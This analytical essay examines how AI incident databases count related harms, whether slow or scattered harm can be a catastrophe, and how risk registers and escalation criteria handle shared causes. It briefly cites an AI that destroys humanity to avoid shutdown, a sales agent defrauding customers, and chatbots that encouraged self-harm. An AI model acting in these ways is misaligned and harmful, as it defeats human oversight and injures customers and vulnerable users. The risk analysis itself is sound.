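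The OECD's definition lets a "series of events" count as one incident, but the OECD's incident monitor often splits a series into several. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles that appear further apart may become separate incidents. A wrongful arrest that makes the news in March, leads to a lawsuit in June and ends in a settlement the next January could appear three times. The monitor also picks up stories about general patterns, so one entry may cover many cases. By mid-2026, it listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

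AI harms take far longer than four days to come to light. Allmendinger and colleagues, who pooled both sources with a third, found that where both dates were known, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For more than half of their 9,001 incidents, the records did not state when the harm began. That makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same episode.

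### The same question in two databases

The *pragmatic classification framework* searched both databases for the same kind of harm. Its SORT method requires an analyst to specify who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to harm (the opportunity), what to count (the risk event) and over what period (the timeframe). Its main example concerns conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The events to be counted each year were those conversations in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour or failed to discourage them.

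| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated number of such conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025 included three safety tests and three general stories. Most of the monitor's 77 entries were duplicates or general stories. After the researchers excluded these, both databases showed a threefold increase in individual cases. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between the databases comes from how each groups news stories.

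The entries also differ greatly in size. A language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the general stories. One entry might concern a single death and another thousands of conversations, so an average severity per incident would mean little.

The researchers treat such totals only as a lower bound on the harm. To estimate the full number, they combined OpenAI's published rates with figures on chatbot use. They also estimated that conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. From incident counts alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting more dangerous to each person who turned to them. The more favourable reading depends on other companies' chatbots behaving like OpenAI's, and the researchers gave it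 a weight of only 59% in their model.

A count is a safe lower bound only if missing cases outnumber duplicates and false allegations. They surely do for chatbot conversations, which almost never make the news, but they may not for deaths in robotaxi crashes, which are rare and get heavy coverage. If three people died in such crashes in one year and the monitor split the coverage into five entries, the count would be too high.

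### Merging three databases

Allmendinger and colleagues tried to remove the duplicates systematically. Their third source was the AIAAIC repository, a database of AI incidents and controversies that, like the AI Incident Database, relies on human editors. The merging went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article.
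2. A language model screened the OECD monitor's remaining events and dropped those in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part in it.
3. Software formed clusters of records that had similar wording and were dated within 45 days of one another.
4. The model divided each cluster into incidents.
5. The model compared pairs that might still belong together, including pairs of human-edited records. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, two further runs examined the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority decided.

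Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the two human-edited databases and 6,129 from the monitor. The paper doesn't report how many records went in or how many the model merged. The monitor alone listed 14,530 incidents and hazards by mid-2026, but screening as well as merging reduced that number, so the reduction doesn't show how many were duplicates.

The model was instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". In the last step, it reviewed its decisions to merge two records but not its decisions to leave them separate, so a wrong separation was more likely to remain than a wrong merge.

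This is a reasonable choice for a research database. A duplicate gives one event too much weight, but a researcher can still find and remove it, whereas nobody can study an incident that has been merged into another. However, the incident count will tend to be too high.

Failing to merge records of the same incident can also distort severity, making the total harm look too large or each incident look too small. Suppose an AI system causes 60 deaths over several months, and the database has two records of the episode. If each record covers the whole episode, adding them gives a false total of 120 deaths. If one record covers the first 35 deaths and the other covers the remaining 25, neither exceeds a threshold of 50.

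Someone searching for catastrophes might prefer the opposite rule. If a wrong merge raises a false alarm, she can correct it by reading the reports, but a missed merge may hide the case she is looking for.

The instructions don't settle the sales agent case either. They tell the model to join records of one continuous episode "by the same system and actor", but to keep records separate when different actors cause the same harm. The case again counts as one incident if the actor is the developer, and as 400 if the actor is the firm.

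### Two warnings from incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a person under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The researchers warn that slow harms, such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. They recorded 316 incidents of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but they caution against concluding that sexualisation outweighs slower harms. If one in ten cases of sexualisation were reported but only one in 100 cases of addiction, the true numbers would be 3,160 and 7,900.

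One of their cases shows how a slow harm can enter the record. A 14-year-old boy grew attached to a companion chatbot over several months before he died by suicide. The researchers classified the harm to him as loss of life. If he had survived, his growing attachment would probably have left no record.

Jiao and colleagues also warn that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately, so the number of incidents is not the number of distinct failures. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues found 36 system failures from 2016 to 2019 of a kind that the company responsible had disclosed to investors as a risk. All 36 involved Tesla, so the number describes one company rather than AI companies in general.

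These two problems don't cancel out. Slow harms go missing from the count, while well-known products with dramatic failures fill it.

### Do coders agree on the boundaries?

A direct test of consistency would compare how two people group the same reports into incidents. None of these studies reports such a test, although several measured agreement on other questions.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared a language model's labels for 100 incidents, such as the type of risk, with a human coder's. The kappa was 0.92, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a similar scale, agreement between two members of Jiao's team on 150 incidents was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The *pragmatic classification framework* includes a small comparison between a language model and human assessors, but it tested whether entries matched a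 question.

In all these tests, the coders started from incidents that somebody had already defined. They could agree perfectly on what kind of harm an incident involved and still disagree on whether it was one incident or three. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising the definitions of harm labels reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, and there is no obvious reason to expect agreement on boundaries to be easier.

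Simple percentage agreement would overstate how consistently editors draw boundaries. Two hundred reports form 19,900 pairs, and nearly all of them obviously concern different events. Suppose two editors each merge 100 pairs, but only 50 of those pairs are the same. They would agree on 99.5% of all pairs, even though each had rejected half of the other's merges. Kappa would be about 0.5, which reflects their disagreement much better.

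Researchers could run this test easily because the reports are already public. They would learn most from difficult cases, such as repeated failures of one model at several firms. Two editors would probably agree on how to count nearly every car crash, so a sample full of crashes would make the rules look more consistent than they are.

### Which uses of incident counts survive?

Some uses of incident records barely depend on how incidents are separated. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, and an engineer can learn from its cause regardless of whether the database lists it once or five times. Counts can also provide a lower bound for harms that seldom reach the press.

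Shares are usually more reliable than totals when the same method produces both. In *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a talk on its monitor, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all detected AI-related events remained stable. If the software split every story in two, the counts of incidents and of all events would both double, and the share would stay the same. But the software may split incidents more often than other AI news, because lawsuits and investigations keep incidents in the papers for longer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share of coverage, which is a good measure of media attention but a weaker one of harm.

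A large difference between types of harm can remain even when many incidents are miscounted. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with company filings, they found that companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures, compared with 98% of harms to society such as disinformation. Even if half of the system failures whose risk type had been disclosed were duplicates, removing them would raise the 33% only to about 50%.

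Trends within one database are useful if its editors apply the same rules throughout. A researcher comparing years before and after a rule change should check a sample of older incidents under the new rules. Comparing totals from different databases is much less informative, because the databases group reports differently.

Comparing single records with a severity threshold is the least reliable way to use them. Merging two records can turn a case with 35 deaths into one with 60, and an editor may keep them separate just to make them easier to find, without judging either to be less serious. Anyone applying a threshold to these records would need to go back to the reports, group the related ones in each plausible way, and check whether the classification changes.

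## Whether slow or scattered harm can be a catastrophe

People who group the reports in the same way can still disagree about whether the total harm is a catastrophe. Some think a catastrophe has to be a concentrated shock, like an explosion. Others think a large enough total qualifies, even if the harm is slow or scattered. English judges, disaster statisticians and researchers on existential risk have all faced versions of this disagreement.

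### Covid-19 and the nurseries

In 2024, the Court of Appeal in England had to decide whether the arrival of a disease could be a "catastrophe". The insurer Covéa had covered children's nurseries for income lost in closures not caused by physical damage. The nurseries closed on 20 March 2020 because of Covid-19 and stayed closed until July, according to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024). Covéa paid them, then claimed about £69.3 million from its reinsurer, UnipolSai, a figure given in Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*.

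The reinsurance paid for losses above £10 million from each "loss occurrence". The contract defined this as all individual losses "arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe", but it did not define "catastrophe".

UnipolSai argued that a catastrophe had to be an event, whereas Covid-19 was a state of affairs. It also argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden, violent and capable of causing physical damage.

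The history of the wording gave this argument some support. Menzies (2024), in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation*, recounts that reinsurance contracts used to group losses from "any one event". Reinsurers looked for a narrower term after a long winter freeze threatened them with large combined losses. Robert Kiln, who helped write the standard wording, recalled that his working party chose "catastrophe" partly because "it implied a violent happening".

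The court rejected all of UnipolSai's arguments, for reasons set out in Seeger's *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*. If the parties had meant "event", they could have used that word. The contract allowed for a flood lasting three weeks, and riots and floods often build up gradually, so a catastrophe did not have to be sudden or violent. The judges also found that the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" did not require physical damage. Estates Gazette's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance plc* explains that by late 2019, when the parties made the contract, insurers commonly covered closures caused by disease.

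The Court of Appeal was upholding a decision by Mr Justice Foxton, who had described what this contract did require. HFW's *Reinsurance “catastrophes” and “hours clauses”* lists four features:

- The catastrophe must be able to cause the individual losses directly.
- It must be a coherent and readily identifiable happening.
- It should be possible to say roughly when it began and ended.
- It must be a large change for the worse.

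Foxton also distinguished between losses that arise from a catastrophe and losses that are catastrophic only in total. Thousands of unrelated claims in one bad year might ruin an insurer, but the insurer could not group them for that reason. Here he agreed with the reinsurers that a large total was not enough without an identifiable cause.

### A one-week limit and a four-month closure

The contract also had an "hours clause", which limited each loss occurrence to a set number of consecutive hours. The limit was between 72 and 504 hours for listed perils such as earthquakes and floods, and 168 hours (one week) for everything else. Covéa could choose when the week began.

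UnipolSai argued that a closed nursery suffered a new loss each day, so only the income lost during that week counted. If the losses were spread evenly over about 15 weeks, they came to roughly £5 million a week. That was half of the £10 million Covéa had to bear itself, so UnipolSai would have paid nothing.

The judges decided instead that each nursery suffered a single loss on the day it closed, much as if a fire had damaged the building that day. Because that loss first occurred within the week, all the income the nursery lost in later months counted too. The judges called UnipolSai's approach artificial and objected to "slicing and dicing" a loss that the original insurer had calculated over the whole closure.

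This reasoning works for harm that starts at one time and then continues, as when the nurseries all closed together, but not for harm that starts at many different times. The sales agent cheated different customers on different days, so a 168-hour limit would group together only about $55 million of their $1.2 billion in losses. A faulty AI update that locked 200,000 people out of their bank accounts one night and kept them out for months would be a closer parallel to the nurseries.

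### How far the ruling reaches

The judges were interpreting one contract, and HFW expects the meaning of "catastrophe" to go on depending on the facts and the policy. They were also reviewing a decision by arbitrators, which they could overturn only for an error of law. According to 4 Pump Court, they held that the arbitrators had been entitled to call the outbreak a catastrophe. (Estates Gazette reports that they went further and called the conclusion "plainly correct".)

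The outbreak also grew exponentially in the first three weeks of March 2020, and the judges said this would have been sudden enough if suddenness had been required. The case is therefore good authority that a catastrophe need not be violent, but weaker authority that one can build up over years.

Courts have reached different conclusions about Covid-19 when interpreting other words. Menzies notes that in an earlier Supreme Court case, Lord Hamblen concluded that the outbreak lacked the particular time, place and manner that make something an "event". In another case, the Court of Appeal accepted that the disease's arrival in the UK was an "occurrence". California's AI statute requires a "single incident", which is closer to "event" than to "catastrophe", so a developer could argue that the Covéa decision has no bearing on it.

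Foxton and Menzies disagree about how much slow harm Foxton's approach would cover. Foxton thought it would still exclude most states of affairs, and Simmons & Simmons' *Covid Business Interruption Disputes* links this to his requirement that the catastrophe itself cause the losses directly. Menzies doubts that it would exclude so many. Some very long states of affairs might qualify if a catastrophe needs only a definable beginning and end and a bad enough period in between.

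The sales agent case might well meet Foxton's requirements. The fraud began when firms started using the agent, ended five months later and made things much worse for their customers. A gradual rise in loneliness among chatbot users probably would not meet them, because nobody could say even roughly when it began.

### Disasters too small to record

Statisticians have to decide what counts as a disaster before they can count disasters. The Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run since 1988, contains more than 26,000. Its *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as a situation or event that overwhelms local capacity, and describes it as "often sudden", so slow disasters can also qualify.

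According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster must normally meet at least one of these conditions:

- At least ten people died or went missing.
- At least 100 people were affected, injured or made homeless.
- Somebody called for international assistance or declared an emergency.

These thresholds are much lower than California's, but they too apply to each disaster separately. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* describes a hypothetical village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine. If the village has no power to declare an emergency and copes with help from nearby, the database omits the disaster, even though a tenth of the population has died.

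Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, who run the EM-DAT disaster database, acknowledge in *EM-DAT* that disasters with little impact are more likely to go unnoticed, that entry criteria make this worse, and that the missing losses can be significant when added together. They also note that the database has always excluded pandemics. Its entries for 2020 and 2021 account for about 36,000 deaths, while the pandemic was associated with 14.9 million excess deaths in those years, according to figures in PreventionWeb's *Disaster losses and statistics*. A harm can therefore be missing from a list of disasters for reasons unrelated to its size.

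In 2019, the UN's disaster risk office (UNISDR) used 320,000 records from 104 countries to study smaller disasters. Its report, *Progress in achieving the global targets of the Sendai Framework*, reports that small and medium disasters caused 68.5% of economic losses from 2005 to 2017. It also found that countries' reported death counts averaged 39% higher than EM-DAT's, and were up to 300% higher in some years.

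Large disasters still caused most of the deaths. PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk* estimates that small, recurrent disasters account for 14% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries, but at least 42% of economic losses. Someone who cares mainly about lives therefore has more reason to focus on large events than someone who cares about livelihoods.

UN analysts have generally treated a disaster as small if it killed fewer than 30 people and destroyed fewer than 600 houses. A flood that killed 20 people could be small by that standard and still qualify for EM-DAT, so the 68.5% is not the share of losses that EM-DAT misses.

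PreventionWeb calls any such line arbitrary, and moving it can greatly change the result. It cites an analysis of floods in 30 countries over 40 years, in which small floods caused about 70% of the deaths. But those small floods killed 40 people on average, so many of them must have been above the UN's usual line. The large floods killed 6,200 on average, which implies about 360 small floods for every large one.

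The counting unit may also affect the UN's figures. According to another document on PreventionWeb, Hurricane Mitch in Honduras would be one record in EM-DAT but many local records in DesInventar, the system that holds countries' own data. If analysts applied the 30-death line to each local record, they would classify parts of a very large hurricane as small disasters and overstate the share of losses from small disasters.

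Even with these doubts, the losses that event thresholds leave out are clearly large, and slow disasters add to them. When analysts included slow-onset hazards such as drought, their estimate of yearly losses in Asia and the Pacific more than quadrupled, to $675 billion.

The UN, however, classes the small disasters as "extensive risk" rather than as catastrophes, and uses "intensive risk" for rare, severe disasters with potentially catastrophic effects. The distinction is useful in practice because a government can usually reduce frequent small losses more cheaply than it can insure them, while insurance is normally cheaper for rare and very large losses, at least up to a point. The figures strongly support measuring scattered harm, but they give weaker support for calling it catastrophic.

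### Accumulative and decisive existential risk

The same question arises about existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Toby Ord's definition requires a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of AI risk. Its standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and destroys humanity to get resources or to avoid being switched off. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she contrasts this view with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI contributes to many smaller disruptions through such means as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Together these would weaken society's ability to recover, until an event triggered an irreversible collapse.

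This can happen only if damage outpaces recovery. Suppose each disruption destroys 3% of a society's original capacity to cope, and the society regains only 2% before the next one. After 30 rounds of damage and recovery, it will have lost 30% of that capacity, and a shock it could once have survived might destroy it. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the critical threshold lies, so an assessor cannot yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to collapse.

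Her scenario is partly compatible with the view that catastrophes are concentrated shocks, because it ends in a collapse that could be sudden. Someone who holds that view could call the collapse the catastrophe and the earlier disruptions its causes. But the trigger might be a modest event, such as a banking failure that the society would have survived ten years earlier. An assessor who looked only for large shocks would have little reason to worry about the trigger.

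In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden event, because ordinary, incremental progress could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people can't get it back. These social systems serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less need to keep its workers healthy and educated.

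This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in what AI can do. Most of the steps would look like normal business decisions, such as a firm replacing its accountants. A severity threshold would help little, because many of the steps would cause no harm that a law could measure.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two ideas as one risk, "gradual loss of control". It traces a path from widespread use of AI to mass unemployment that leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. It describes the risk as not centered on a single defining event, but its definition includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. This tension probably comes from merging Kasirzadeh's account, which has a trigger, with Kulveit and colleagues' account, which doesn't need one.

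A published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises the mechanisms in both accounts. It points out that such scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power.

That assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, so a society whose markets and institutions were failing might be unable to keep developing it. The damage from AI could then slow down before society collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues can defend the assumption more easily, because in their scenario the economy may grow quickly while people lose their place in it. Their scenario still requires AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly every important role.

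Both accounts are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of a decline already under way. They make a good case that an existential catastrophe need not be sudden, but they provide little evidence of how likely a slow one is.

### Reasons to treat concentrated harm as special

Concentrated harm may overwhelm the people who respond to it, bankrupt those who have to pay, do permanent damage or leave no time to correct the cause. Suddenness makes most of these problems more likely, but slow harm can also cause all of them. These problems are a better reason to treat sudden harm differently than the usual meaning of "catastrophe", which is a weak reason, as the Covéa case showed. A single-event rule also has practical advantages, such as a clear reporting deadline.

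Harm concentrated in one time and place can overwhelm responders. Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 200 serious injuries a day. If 3,000 people are injured in one night, some will wait two weeks, and people will die who could have been saved. If the same number are injured over five months, the hospitals get about 20 patients a day and can treat them all. Scattering the harm across places has a similar effect, since 60 poisonings in 60 towns give each town's hospital one patient. When concentration increases the total harm in this way, there is good reason to treat concentrated harm differently.

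Whether slow or scattered harm becomes a catastrophe depends on how its rate compares with the capacity to respond. A mental health service that can take 100 new patients a week but gets 110 will have 520 people waiting after a year. If chatbots caused the extra ten cases a week, they would overwhelm the service without any single newsworthy emergency.

**Insolvency.** Imagine that the sales agent's developer has $500 million in cash, makes a profit of $100 million a month and has to repay all $1.2 billion. It can't pay the whole sum at once, but its profits would cover payments spread over a year. If it had to pay over the five months in which the losses arose, it would run out of money in the fourth.

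Slow harm can also ruin a company because the claims for compensation come years later. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims over exposures that went back decades. It had sold its products for years without setting aside enough money to compensate the people they injured.

The victims can become insolvent too. Spreading $1.2 billion in losses over 200,000 customers reduces the average loss to $6,000, but a family with $4,000 in savings still can't absorb that, whether or not the agent cheated anyone else that day. The UN report found that low-income households and communities usually bear the losses from small disasters.

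Irreversibility has the weakest connection with suddenness. The Flash Crash was sudden and enormous, yet share prices mostly recovered within an hour. A language can die out over generations as parents stop teaching it to their children, and it is very hard to revive. Sixty deaths are equally permanent whether they happen in one building or in 60 towns.

Sudden harm is sometimes harder to reverse because it destroys the means of recovery. A town that loses two of its 40 nurses each year can train replacements, but if it loses all 40 in one night, nobody is left to train them. Gradual disempowerment could have the same effect if the people who wanted to reverse it no longer controlled the institutions they would need.

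The reason most closely tied to suddenness is that a sudden harm, such as an explosion, leaves no time to correct the model. This reason underlies OpenAI's question about whether a harm would be instantaneous. The sales agent's developer has five months to correct it, and stopping it after one month would save customers $960 million.

But if the fraud went undetected for 117 days, the median delay in Allmendinger and colleagues' records, customers would already have lost about $920 million. People may also notice a slow harm and still not act, for instance because any firm that stopped using AI would lose business to its rivals.

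## How an AI risk assessment can count related harms

Some regulators want developers to assess a model before they release it, because preventing harm usually costs less than repairing it. At that stage there are no incidents to count, so the assessor lists possible ones. Many organisations keep this list in a risk register, a table where each row describes one scenario and scores its likelihood and severity. Someone has to decide how much harm to include in each row, and that decision can affect the scenario's grade.

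Assessors often turn the two scores into a grade with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, guidance from the New Zealand government, describes a five-by-five grid as a common format. In one version, the assessor multiplies the scores to get a result from 1 to 25. An assessor of the sales agent might use these scales:

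| Score | Chance per year | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.5% | Below $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $10 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above $1 billion |

Suppose that a result of 15 or more is high, 8 to 14 is medium and anything less is low.

### How splitting lowers the grade

If each of the 400 firms has a 1% yearly chance of a $3 million fraud, its row scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving a low risk score of 6. A register with one row for each firm would contain only 400 low risks.

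Another assessor with the same beliefs about the firms could write a single row for fraud by the agent at any firm. Even if frauds at different firms are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least four firms have a fraud in the same year, which would cost customers $12 million or more. That row scores 5 × 4 = 20, well inside the top grade.

Splitting can lower the likelihood score too. If the first assessor gave each firm a separate row for each quarter of the year, the chance for each row would be about 0.25%. She would then have 1,600 rows, each scoring only 3.

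She may not mean to hide anything. Each row in a register usually has an owner who has to manage the risk, and the obvious owner of a fraud at one firm is that firm. But the matrix gives her no way to combine the rows afterward. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard that lists "risks cannot be aggregated" among the method's limitations. Nobody can define how many low risks equal a medium one, so even 400 rows rated low can't be added up to a higher rating.

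### Cox's critique of risk matrices

In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that risk matrices have problems even when nobody splits related harms. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give very different risks the same grade. On the scales above, a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million and a 5% chance of losing $10 million both score 6, although the second expected loss is 100 times the first.

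Cox's most serious finding is that using a risk matrix can be worse than guessing when more severe hazards are less frequent. For example, a matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high and the rest as low. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix grades it as low because both are low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix grades it as medium because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035.

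Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this pattern is common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst hazards. They tested the critique on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, where the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The matrix still ranked the infections sensibly, though its "low" grade covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Wrong rankings appeared only when they added four invented hazards, calculated from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend keeping matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods.

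Replacing the scores with numbers would only partly help with the sales agent. Anyone could then add up the rows' expected losses, but the $12 million total would be the same whether the frauds were independent or shared a cause.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a similar problem with backup equipment. If a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, two independent pumps should both fail only once in 10,000. In practice, a bad batch of oil or a maintenance error can stop both. Nuclear safety studies have found that such shared causes are the main reason backups fail to help.

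The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from a common cause. If p is the chance that one component fails, then:

Chance that all fail together = β × p

Chance that each fails separately = (1 − β) × p

With a beta factor of 10%, the two pumps would both fail roughly once in 1,000 attempts, about ten times as often as independent pumps.

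For the 400 firms, p is 1% a year. If β is 10%, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a fraud of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared fault causes frauds at all of them. The assessor therefore adds a row to the register for a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1.2 billion loss, which none of the other rows implied. Each firm's risk is still about 1%, and the expected loss for all 400 is still about $12 million a year. The beta factor gives the assessor a specific scenario to record, which the variance calculation for correlated firms does not, since it measures only how widely yearly losses vary.

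| Beta factor | Yearly chance of a $1.2 billion loss | Chance within ten years | Expected yearly loss from the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none | Practically none | $0 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | $120,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1.2 million |
| 30% | 1 in 333 | 3% | $3.6 million |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 10% | $12 million |

The chance of the large loss rises in proportion to β, so misjudging β by a factor of three misjudges the chance by the same factor. Leaving β out causes a much larger error. If the assessor assumes independence, a $1.2 billion loss appears practically impossible, but even a beta factor of 1% makes it a risk that many regulators would want to know about.

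Adding the row doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay attention to it. On the scales above, a 0.1% chance scores 1 and a $1.2 billion loss scores 5, so the row's result is 5. A fraud at a single firm scores 6, even though its expected loss is one-fortieth as large. Organisations can catch this mistake by following the Digital.govt.nz guidance, which is to set the lowest likelihood so that they could accept even the worst impact at that level. A regulator who would not accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1.2 billion needs a lowest band that starts well below 0.5%.

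The beta factor also exaggerates the size of shared failures, because it assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. An AI fault might lead to fraud only at firms that gave the agent certain instructions. If each shared fault hit half the firms, it would have to occur once in 500 years to account for the same 0.1% of each firm's risk, and would cost $600 million. If it hit a tenth of them, it would have to occur once in 100 years and would cost $120 million. Engineers have more detailed models that assign a probability to each possible number of simultaneous failures, but these need more data.

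### How to estimate it

With enough records, an assessor could estimate β by dividing the number of failures that came from shared causes by the total number of failures. If insurers recorded 200 frauds by AI agents and traced 20 of them to faults that affected several firms, β would be about 10%. But all 20 might have come from one fault, in which case the estimate would have been zero if that fault had not occurred.

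Nuclear engineers have worked with this kind of data for decades. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) compared the beta factor with other methods on simulated records made as sparse as real ones. AI records are likely to be worse, since an insurer may not know which model a firm was using, and AI models change faster than plant equipment such as pumps.

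When there are too few records to estimate the factor β, engineers sometimes use a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, bases β on features such as how far apart the components are and how much their designs differ. For AI, assessors could check whether the firms use the same model version, receive updates on the same day, copy their instructions from the same template and rely on the same monitoring software. The answers would indicate whether β should be higher or lower, but the assessors would still have to choose the numbers. Values from machinery may be unreliable for AI, because two pumps of the same design differ slightly in wear and manufacture, while two copies of a model can be identical.

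A third way is to test the agent. A developer could copy the instructions and tools of 40 of the firms, put all 40 versions of the agent through the same difficult sales conversations, and see how often the same conversation leads several versions to deceive the customer. If an update makes 36 of the 40 versions start to deceive customers, the failures clearly share a cause. The test would show how far a known fault is likely to spread, but it would not give a yearly probability.

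Until one of these methods produces a good estimate of β, an assessor could report the result for several values, as in the table. A reader who doubts the 10% can then see the result for 1% or 30%.

### Assessing a whole nuclear site

Nuclear regulators also had to decide how much to assess at once. For decades, safety studies mostly covered one reactor at a time, even at sites with several. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled backup power for several reactors at once. One group of workers had to deal with all the affected reactors, and three melted down. Canada's nuclear regulator has since required operators to consider accidents that affect more than one reactor on a site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has published methods for doing so.

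If six reactors each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a meltdown and the causes are independent, the chance that at least one melts down in a year is about 1 in 1,700, and the chance that all six do is almost zero. If every meltdown comes from a shared cause such as a flood, the chance of any meltdown falls to 1 in 10,000, but all six reactors melt down together. A study of one reactor would give a risk of 1 in 10,000 in both cases.

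For AI, the equivalent of a nuclear site would be one model and every product built on it. An assessor could keep each firm's row, which the firm needs to manage its own risk, and add a row for the model. Nuclear analysts similarly have to study each reactor before they can study the whole site.

A nuclear site is easier to assess in one important way, because it has a fence and usually a single operator who knows how many reactors are inside. The firms using the sales agent have 400 owners, and some may have bought the agent from a reseller without knowing whose model it uses.

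### A stress test that grouped incidents

A regulator who receives reports after release has a related problem, because each report may look minor until somebody connects it with others. Gomez and colleagues built a connecting step into their criteria for international escalation. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the field, such as military use, outside the scope of the rules?
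3. Did a model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
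7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The fourth question allows for three kinds of root cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. The paper doesn't give the lengths of these windows, so two regulators could apply the question to the sales agent and disagree about whether to count a fraud in January together with one in May.

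Of the ten cases, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lesser alert and three required no action. Grouping contributed to four of the five escalations: the sexualised images from Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian-funded influence campaign and an attempt to fill AI training data with propaganda. Only the fifth, a state-sponsored hacking campaign, qualified for escalation immediately. If the researchers had assessed each report separately, as under California's statute, they might have escalated only that case.

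The paper describes the psychological harm case as escalating on severity, although it did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm. This is the same apparent inconsistency as in the Grok case. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but the criteria do not add harm across categories. Under a strict reading, neither case meets the severity test. Neither triggered question 3 either, so the number of escalated cases would fall from five to three.

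The researchers were probably right that both cases deserved attention, but they seem to have relied on judgment that isn't in the written criteria. Another team applying those criteria literally might reach a different result.

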